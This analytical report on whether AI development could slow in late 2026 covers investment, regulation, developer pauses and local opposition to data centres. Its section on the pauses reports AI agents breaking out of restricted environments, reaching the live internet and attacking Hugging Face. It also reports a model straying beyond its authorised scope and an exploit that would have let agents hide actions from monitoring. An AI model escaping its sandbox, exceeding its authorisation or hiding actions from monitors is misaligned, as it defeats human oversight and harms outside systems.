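On 5 November the S&P 500 index of US shares fell 4.4 percent, its worst day since April 2025, and the chip company Nvidia fell 9.3 percent. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* attributes the sell-off to expensive borrowing and to a greater chance of forced pauses in data-centre construction after the Democrats won the midterm elections two days earlier. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) puts more weight on overinvestment,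 because AI shares had already fallen sharply before the election.

Lenders matter more than shareholders to a company that builds with borrowed money. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud provider, had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September. In April, its bonds due in 2031 had traded at 98.63 cents on the dollar, a record low at the time (Treasury & Risk, 2026). By 25 November, their price had fallen so far that they yielded almost 18 percent a year, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

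CoreWeave (2026) reported interest costs of $846 million for the third quarter, four times its operating income. That is roughly 7 percent a year on its debt, so new borrowing at 18 percent would cost about two and a half times as much. But lenders can change their minds quickly. In June, The Next Web (2026) reported that they had regained confidence in CoreWeave after a similar scare the previous winter.

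In a Bank of America survey of fund managers conducted between 6 and 12 November, 52 percent expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*. The share was 30 percent in October, according to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*. These are expectations rather than evidence of a cut, and the managers answered within days of a crash. But only 16 percent wanted any increase in capital spending, which does show pressure on the companies.

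### What happened to OpenAI's revenue

In late September, the press reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was approaching $70 billion. In early October, OpenAI told investors that the September figure was almost $50 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026).

Anthropic's figure includes sales made through cloud partners such as Amazon, and OpenAI's does not. To compare the companies, investors had adjusted OpenAI's revenue upward, which gave $40 billion in August. OpenAI then reported growth of over 70 percent, and applying that growth to the $40 billion produced the $70 billion figure, as Exame's *Receita da OpenAI se aproxima de US$ 50 bilhões, diz Financial Times* (2026) explains.

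The Wall Street Journal's December report put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November. On the company's own measure, revenue had risen from $20 billion at the start of the year, then stayed flat for two months. It was nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. In early October, OpenAI had told investors to expect at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026).

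OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months, which people familiar with its finances largely blamed on the weak debut of its latest model, GPT-6.2. Developers fund training partly because they expect better models to bring in more money, so a few more releases like this one would make the next training run harder to finance. Two flat months at one company do not establish that pattern. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion in July, although the two companies are hard to compare because they count revenue differently.

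### Has any large company cut its plans?

Fitzgerald's table of the companies' forecasts for capital spending shows no general retreat.

| Date of forecast | Amazon | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $200 billion | $175–185 billion | $115–135 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) |
| July 2026 | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $130–145 billion | $175 billion |
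| October 2026 | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $135–145 billion | $170 billion |

Only Microsoft lowered its forecast, and it blamed partners' delays in delivering computing capacity. Its finance chief expected some of that capacity to arrive, and spending to grow faster, in the first half of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026). Press accounts differ on which twelve months the $170 billion covers, so any total for the four companies is approximate. Amazon and Google both said they would spend considerably more in 2027.

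The neoclouds also kept building. On 10 November, CoreWeave raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast by $2 billion, making the range $37 to $39 billion (CNA, *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts*, 2026). Two days later, its competitor Nebius announced plans to spend $40 to $45 billion in 2027. Nebius expects advance payments from customers and loans secured on its assets to cover 75 to 85 percent of this (Jolyen, *Nebius Plans $45 Billion AI Infrastructure Spending Despite Microsoft Project Delays*, 2026).

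CoreWeave is also relying on advance payments from customers. Its finance chief ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Customers such as Microsoft and Meta are thus taking over part of the lenders' role. This keeps construction going but leaves the customers with more of the risk.

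### Share prices, investment and research compute

A fall in share prices does not take cash out of a company, because shareholders sell to one another. In February 2026 the four largest spenders lost $950 billion in market value after they reported results and plans to spend about $610 billion. They later raised those plans by more than $100 billion. The Decoder suggests one reason is that a cut could look like a loss of confidence and push the shares down further, since much of the companies' market value depends on expected AI profits.

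Lower share prices hurt companies that need to sell new shares. OpenAI recently cut the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was seeking. But Anthropic raised $81 billion in November, after the crash, in the largest public offering ever.

A cut in investment would slow the growth of compute but not necessarily reduce the total. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. Adding $410 billion for 2025 and about $730 billion for 2026 gives $1.39 trillion, more than half of it from 2026. The table shows how this total would grow in 2027 under different levels of spending. The table's 25 percent increase is a July forecast by the bank UBS, which also expected growth of only 6 percent in 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端巨擘資本支出估降溫* (2026).

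| Spending in 2027 | Total since the start of 2024 | Growth of the total in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to $1 trillion | $2.39 trillion | 72 percent |
| Rises by 25 percent | $2.30 trillion | 66 percent |
| Stays at $730 billion | $2.12 trillion | 53 percent |
| Falls by half | $1.76 trillion | 26 percent |

The total grew by 111 percent in 2026, so every row shows a slowdown, but even if spending halved, the total would still grow by about a quarter. These figures measure spending, and compute would not follow it exactly because companies retire old chips, new chips do more per dollar, and some of the money goes to things other than AI.

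Research compute can rise or fall independently of total compute. If customers want more than data centres can supply, developers have a reason to move computers from research to paying work. MacCarthy and Klaus expect slower construction to have this effect, and they welcome it because they think existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. If customers lose interest instead, the chips that served them become available for research, provided someone can pay to run them.

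Chips can also pass from one developer to another. xAI already shares computing capacity with Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Will Someone Finally Blink in the AI Spending War?*. A bust that ruined one developer might therefore leave its rivals with more compute.

Research compute would probably fall across the industry only if several developers ran short of money at once. This is possible because their finances are closely connected. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that would be nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its annualised revenue. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI under a contract worth about $300 billion, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026). *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, by the columnist Katie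 Martin, cites a Bank for International Settlements finding that more than half of the investment in AI firms comes from other AI firms. If one large developer could not pay its suppliers, they would have less to invest in the others.

### Shortages of power and memory

Some limits on compute, such as access to power, would remain even if money were plentiful. Power problems delayed a project in Vineland, New Jersey, where Nebius had promised Microsoft computing capacity. The site's operator shut down its temporary generators earlier than planned while switching to fuel cells. New Jersey had fined the operator $1.1 million for running gas generators without the required permits. Nebius now expects to deliver just over half the capacity by the end of 2026 and the rest in the second quarter of 2027.

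Memory chips are also scarce. J.P. Morgan expected the price of DRAM, the working memory in computers, to rise more than 400 percent from the start of 2024 to the end of 2026, according to ITPro's *AI infrastructure spending to top $2 trillion next year* (2026). In April, Mint reported shortages of fibre-optic cable, electric power and undeveloped land. Companies could wait or pay more, but until suppliers can expand, paying more mostly gets a company its supplies ahead of other buyers.

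These shortages make spending a poor guide to compute, because when memory prices rise, some of the growth in spending buys no extra computing power. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) reports that component prices partly explained Meta's higher spending forecast in April. Shortages would also reduce the effect of one company's spending cut, because others still waiting for chips could take the orders it cancelled.

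### Is the build-out too large?

The best evidence that demand can sustain the build-out is the rental price of older chips. CoreWeave says rents for two older generations of Nvidia chips, Ampere and Hopper, rose by 30 to 50 percent in one quarter. If there were already too many AI chips, the older ones should be getting cheaper. Hyperscalers' sales also suggest strong demand. Microsoft's cloud division grew 48 percent in a year and Google's more than doubled, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large US companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget.

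High demand does not guarantee good returns. The investor Jim Chanos, who bets on falling share prices, estimates that CoreWeave earns only 2 to 3 percent before tax on the money invested in it, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). CoreWeave cites $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue, but that revenue depends on whether its customers, including OpenAI, can pay. MacCarthy and Klaus add that businesses are becoming more careful with AI and shifting to cheaper, openly released models.

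Much of the disagreement about whether companies are building too much compute comes from people considering different years. In late 2026 compute was scarce, so the claim that companies had already built too much was weak. High rents for chips in 2026 are much weaker evidence about 2028 or 2029, when data centres now under construction will be competing for customers. By then AI revenue will have to be several times larger to justify the spending. If a glut develops, rents for older chips will probably fall well before companies change their construction plans.

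### What a bust would leave behind

Trained models would still exist after a bust. A model is a set of files that costs almost nothing to copy, and those already released openly would stay available even if their developers went bankrupt. Running them would probably get cheaper as failing companies sold their chips. Gartner expects more than 80 percent of neoclouds, which rent out computing power for AI, to stop operating independently by 2030.

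The historian John Turner calls overinvestment a "useful bubble" when it loses investors' money but leaves society with valuable infrastructure. In Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026), he gives the 19th-century railways and the dot-com boom as examples. But AI hardware ages much faster than railway track. About 65 percent of Google's investment in technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35 percent goes to data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

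After a long bust, developers would therefore have buildings and power connections but mostly outdated chips. If the bust were short, they could resume training almost immediately, and they might have an *overhang*, meaning resources that accumulate during a slowdown and allow faster progress when it ends.

### The AI winter of the late 1980s

AI has lost funding before. In the early 1980s companies began buying *expert systems*, programs that applied hand-written rules to narrow problems such as checking computer orders. Many of these programs ran on expensive machines designed for Lisp, the programming language that AI researchers favoured. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, once ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. Expert systems also proved costly to maintain, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its AI funding. This downturn is known as an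 "AI winter".

The AI winter of the late 1980s hurt AI companies more than AI research. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that developers still use to train neural networks. In 1989 researchers at Bell Labs used it to read handwritten digits from US mail. Their work needed little money, and computers kept improving because offices and engineers were buying them.

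Frontier research now needs large data centres, and AI chips improve largely because AI companies pay for them. A loss of funding like the one in the late 1980s would therefore probably slow research more than it did then. However, the systems already in wide use would be far more capable than those of the 1980s.

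## Could regulation or a deliberate pause slow AI development?

Governments could slow AI development by law, and developers could choose to slow it themselves. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some training, but only for days or weeks. Members of Congress also introduced a bill that year to stop the largest training runs. As of early December, the main laws in force in the United States and the European Union did not limit how fast American companies could advance frontier AI.

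### How rules affect the pace

Some rules limit the inputs to AI development, such as the compute a developer may use to train a model. Others set conditions a developer must meet before training or releasing a model. A third group only requires developers to disclose information or accept an audit, which takes staff time but rarely delays a model.

A limit on training compute would slow AI development most directly, but algorithms would keep improving under it. The theory of Whitfill and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the effect. On the older trend, the time horizon doubled every seven months while algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year. If a law had frozen the size of training runs, algorithms alone would have increased the horizon by 3.5^0.454, or about 1.8-fold a year, and it would have taken about 15 months to double.

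The effect would be smaller if better algorithms caused most of the recent speed-up. Under the same theory, algorithms would have to improve about 24-fold a year to explain the four-month doubling time of 2026. Freezing training runs would then lengthen the doubling time only to about six months. Both calculations assume that developers keep expanding their experiments, so a law that also limited research compute would have a larger effect.

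A condition on AI development slows a developer only until the developer meets it. Two weeks of required safety tests add no delay if the company would have run them anyway. A condition that nobody knows how to meet, such as proof that a model can never escape human control, amounts to a ban.

Conditions on release also leave developers free to use unreleased models in their own research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September, Elon Musk of xAI replied that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Public models would then improve more slowly even though the companies' internal models kept improving at the same pace.

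### The rules in force

The table lists the main rules and two of the proposals in Congress, roughly from the most to the least direct effect on pace.

| Rule | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Stops large training runs | Introduced in Congress |
| US chip export controls | Limit compute for Chinese developers | In force, tightened in November |
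| FRONTIER Act (US) | Requires audits and lets the government suspend dangerous work | Introduced in Congress |
| EU AI Act | Sets conditions for offering models in Europe | Enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Requires safety plans and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Requires safety plans and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
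| White House accord | Encourages audits | Signed in September 2026, voluntary |

The chip controls are the only rules in force here that limit compute directly, and the US government has both loosened and tightened them. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

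Chinese developers could still rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. To address this, a rule of 16 November requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The controls therefore slow Chinese developers but not American ones. While chips are scarce, the controls may even help American developers, who can buy chips that Chinese companies cannot.

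The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can demand information, impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and make a developer restrict or withdraw a model in Europe. Losing the European market would be costly, but a developer could still train its next model elsewhere and use it internally.

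The laws of California and New York mostly concern disclosure, as does the White House accord that President Trump signed with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord largely consists of voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A company could follow both laws and the accord and still train models as fast as its compute allowed.

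### What the new Congress might pass

In November 2026 voters gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, starting in January. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not yet agreed on which ideas to include in a final bill.

The proposal that would slow AI development the most is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and that violations could bring up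 to 20 years in prison.

The EU uses the same compute threshold to decide which developers have extra duties, but this bill would pause training above it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that much compute for GPT-4, released in March 2023, so the pause would cover essentially all frontier training. It would last until the new agency's review process was running, which could take years.

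The FRONTIER Act, introduced in June by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has support from both parties. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike most rules on release, this power would cover unreleased models, but it is for emergencies and would not slow ordinary progress.

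Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Representative Ro Khanna plans a stricter bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. His bill would target this feedback loop more directly than a compute limit would.

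Any of these bills would probably need Republican votes. Trump has resisted measures that could hinder the industry, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Even without a veto, a bill would usually need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. A mandatory slowdown therefore looks unlikely before Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless he changes his position or a serious incident changes many votes.

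Tighter chip controls have better prospects. House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, one candidate for inclusion, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 after AI agents had got past security controls or attacked outside systems.

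| Developer | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | 11 days in September |
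| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September |

On 23 October, OpenAI disclosed that it had ended its September pause and resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company fixed the flaws before it resumed training, so the pause allowed some safety work.

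None of the companies has published a measure of how much its pause slowed capabilities, and public tests could hardly have detected an effect. If the time horizon doubles every four months, losing 11 days of progress leaves it about 6 percent shorter than it would have been, and losing two weeks about 8 percent shorter. METR could not rule out errors of 60 percent in the horizons of the strongest models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, either pause would lower the score by about half a point.

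These figures are upper limits, because they assume that all progress stopped. A developer can still plan experiments, analyse results and improve its software while some training is on hold. The delay also depends on which step is paused. A two-week halt to the slowest step could delay the next model by two weeks, but a halt elsewhere might not delay it at all.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra stopped a release, but not necessarily the research behind it. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2, by the end of November, so the decision delayed its public models by at most a couple of months.

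### The case for pacing the frontier

A few weeks' pause to repair security is different from a lasting slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for a lasting slowdown, which he calls "pacing". Under his proposal, developers would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. He says that since the summer AI has begun to speed up AI research considerably, which could let capabilities grow faster than people's ability to understand and control them. The July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

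He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. Current models can deceive people and act on their own, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety work. His argument treats the risk as dependent on the pace of development, and it fails if developers spend the extra time improving their products instead.

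His plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this unilaterally, and OpenAI agreed to match it. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

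In November, Amodei moved from voluntary steps towards legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It also proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Only these last two would directly limit the pace of development. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

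### Would rivals catch up?

The main objection is that a developer or country that slows down loses its lead. If its rivals continue at the old pace, it loses one month of lead for each month its own progress is delayed. With a six-month lead, it could stop completely for six months before they drew level, or continue at half speed for 12 months and make six months' worth of progress in that time.

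A country acting alone could gain the year or two that Amodei wants only if it had a lead at least that long or slowed its rivals too. He therefore supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If the leader slowed down, rivals that depend on distillation would also slow somewhat because they would have fewer new capabilities to copy, but a rival able to advance the frontier by itself would not be held back.

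In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that the US lead is larger than Amodei thinks and that the danger from China is manageable. He also notes that the objection about China applies to a pause by the United States or Anthropic alone, and asks whether Amodei would favour one that included every relevant country and company. Amodei's other reasons for opposing a pause, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, would apply to that pause too.

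Chip controls can also make an agreement on a joint slowdown harder to reach, because a policy that protects the American lead could reduce China's willingness to cooperate. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" with the November rule and threatened countermeasures.

### Can outsiders check that developers have slowed down?

An agreement to slow down does little if companies can break it in secret. To address this, Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in the companies, much as some bank regulators place supervisors inside banks. The evaluators would check training processes as well as finished models, and report incidents.

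METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found weaknesses this way in a pilot review earlier in 2026, including an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI later told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

According to thezvi, developers still have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also thinks companies could easily manipulate the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require. He cites Anthropic as an example, because it wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate one as its own policy.

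Measuring a company's pace requires particularly sensitive information, such as how much compute it uses for research and how well its unreleased models perform. METR was able to read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the public assessment of its acceleration, so inspectors might be able to check compliance even if the public could not. The public would then have to trust the inspectors' judgement.

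Countries would find it harder to verify each other's compliance. Inspectors would need to know where the other country's chips are and what those chips are running, and either government could suspect the other's inspectors of spying. A limit on very large training runs would probably be easier to check than one on algorithmic research, because large runs need big data centres and a lot of power, while researchers can test many ideas on a small number of chips.

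### Delayed benefits and conflicts of interest

A slowdown would also delay benefits that need more capable models, though existing models would keep spreading. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and if he is right, a year's delay could mean many more deaths. He accepts some delay because he thinks it would greatly reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

Critics also question whether Amodei should have much say over the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when the September essay appeared, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Limits that the leading companies agree on could protect them from newer competitors. Karpf agrees with Amodei that competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

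Amodei's November proposal partly addresses this by calling for binding law. He also wants to let states go further than the federal government in most areas and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. The White House wants federal rules to override state AI laws, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less stringent.

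### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange was due by the end of November.

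US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither this exchange nor the incident channel would require anyone to slow down. But they could help the countries reach a later agreement, because governments that test models in similar ways would find it easier to agree on when a model is too dangerous to develop further.

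Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump also spoke in favour of cooperation but opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

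BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a more concrete result, but the official Chinese account does not mention such guardrails or indicate whether the exchange due by November took place. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved.

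## Could public rejection slow AI development?

Voters can slow AI development without a national law or an agreement between developers, because states, counties and towns help decide where companies may build data centres. In 2026 many of these governments rejected proposed data centres. Economists and investors expect the results of the November elections to make data centres slower and more expensive to build, but not to stop their construction, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026).

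### Three forms of rejection

People can refuse to host data centres, refuse to use AI products, or vote for restrictions. If a town refuses to host a data centre, a developer gets its compute later or has to find it elsewhere. Refusals to host could therefore slow frontier AI development only by slowing growth in compute.

A boycott of AI products could slow development by reducing the revenue developers have to spend on the next model, but only if paying customers took part. If only users of free versions left, a developer would lose little revenue and would have more computers available for research.

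There was little sign of such a boycott in 2026. In April, Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects* reported that AI use was increasing among working adults in the United States. People familiar with OpenAI's finances mostly blamed its two months of flat revenue on a weak model. Many people evidently use AI but don't want a data centre nearby.

Voting can have wider effects than either, because elected officials can block a project that a town would accept, or restrict the models themselves. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the sequence that AI executives and Republicans fear, in which voters turn against data centres, Democrats compete to restrict them, and Republicans stop defending the industry. The supply of new compute would then slow, and investors would begin to doubt the spending.

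### Moratoria, ballots and bills

Opposition to data centres is broad. In March 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, with 48 percent of all respondents strongly opposed (Washington Examiner, *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that voter support for data centres in Virginia, one of the largest data centre markets, fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent.

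Local governments have responded with moratoria, which temporarily halt approvals or construction. They passed 173 in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025, according to Michael Bommarito's data, cited in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). By the end of October there were more than 300.

New York introduced the first statewide moratorium. In June its legislature passed a bill to stop permits for a year for data centres above 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul instead signed a narrower executive order on 14 July, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026). The order pauses environmental permits for larger facilities, for one year according to Semafor. Davis and Olson cite an estimate that the order has delayed nearly one gigawatt of capacity.

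On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before large projects are approved. Data Center Resistance, an opposition group, says technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so the votes probably took place where opposition was already well organised.

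Two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, banned data centres outright, with 76 and 77 percent in favour. Many other measures only cap electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or pause approvals temporarily, such as for 180 days. A 25-megawatt cap allows a small data centre but blocks the large campuses that AI developers want.

State elections may matter more than the local votes. *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval after US midterm election* (Doan, Ford and Eckhouse) reports that Democrats who had called for moratoria won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Nine of the 20 main candidates for governor in ten important states wanted to halt new construction, and the nine were split about evenly between the parties, according to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026).

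Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical House bill in June. The bills would stop developers from building new data centres anywhere in the country until Congress passes laws that protect the public from the dangers of AI. Developers could not avoid a local ban by moving to another state. But the president would probably veto either bill, as he would the proposals to restrict training. The bank UBS expects state and local governments to be a bigger obstacle for the industry than Congress, according to iProfesional's *Qué puede pasar con las acciones de 6 gigantes tras cisne negro* (2026).

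### How much has opposition delayed?

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counts the projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| March to June 2025 | 17 | $98 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | almost $68 billion |

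The first two rows come from WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) and the last two from the Hungarian newspaper Népszava (2026). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites a New York Times figure of at least $156 billion for all of 2025, so opposition affected nearly as much investment in the first three months of 2026 as in the previous year.

The count then fell in the second quarter, while moratoria were surging. One possible reason is that governments increasingly act before anyone has proposed a project, as Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes. If a developer avoids a town because of its moratorium, no blocked project is added to the count.

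In other ways, the figures overstate the loss of compute. They combine cancellations with delays, and only six of the 16 projects in the first row were blocked entirely. Developers also apply in several places at once and then choose the best site, according to the bank Goldman Sachs. One property economist expects companies to build only 180 of the 565 GW they are planning (Goldman, 2026, *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built*).

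Estimates of delayed capacity are more useful here and much smaller. The research firm SemiAnalysis, where Barkin and colleagues work, calculated in September that local restrictions covered about 20 GW of planned capacity but threatened to delay only 1.5 GW. Most of the other projects had legal protection or would not need the affected approvals until after the restrictions ended.

The capacity due in 2027 is mostly safe from new restrictions because builders had already started on about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW planned for that year in the 20 largest states. Capacity due in 2028 is more exposed. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62.2 GW that year, and most of that construction has not begun. Texas accounts for close to 30 percent of the 2028 total. A long construction freeze there could affect all of that share but would delay only part of it.

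The Texas environmental regulator stopped issuing data-centre permits in September and resumed on 17 November. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new pause from 19 January until the legislature passes protections. The consultancy Rystad Energy estimates that the new pause would delay about 3 GW if it lasted until new rules took effect in September 2027. If pauses continued for another year, US capacity at the end of 2029 would be about 170 GW instead of 177, according to the firm's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026).

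A loss of 7 GW is less than three months of construction at the rate Rystad Energy expects, and would reduce total capacity by about 4 percent. Under the theory of Whitfill and colleagues, 4 percent less training compute shortens the time horizon by about 2 percent, far too little for METR to detect. This estimate leaves out the effect of fewer experiments. Frontier developers could also lose more than others if their own campuses were delayed, or less if they outbid other customers for the remaining space.

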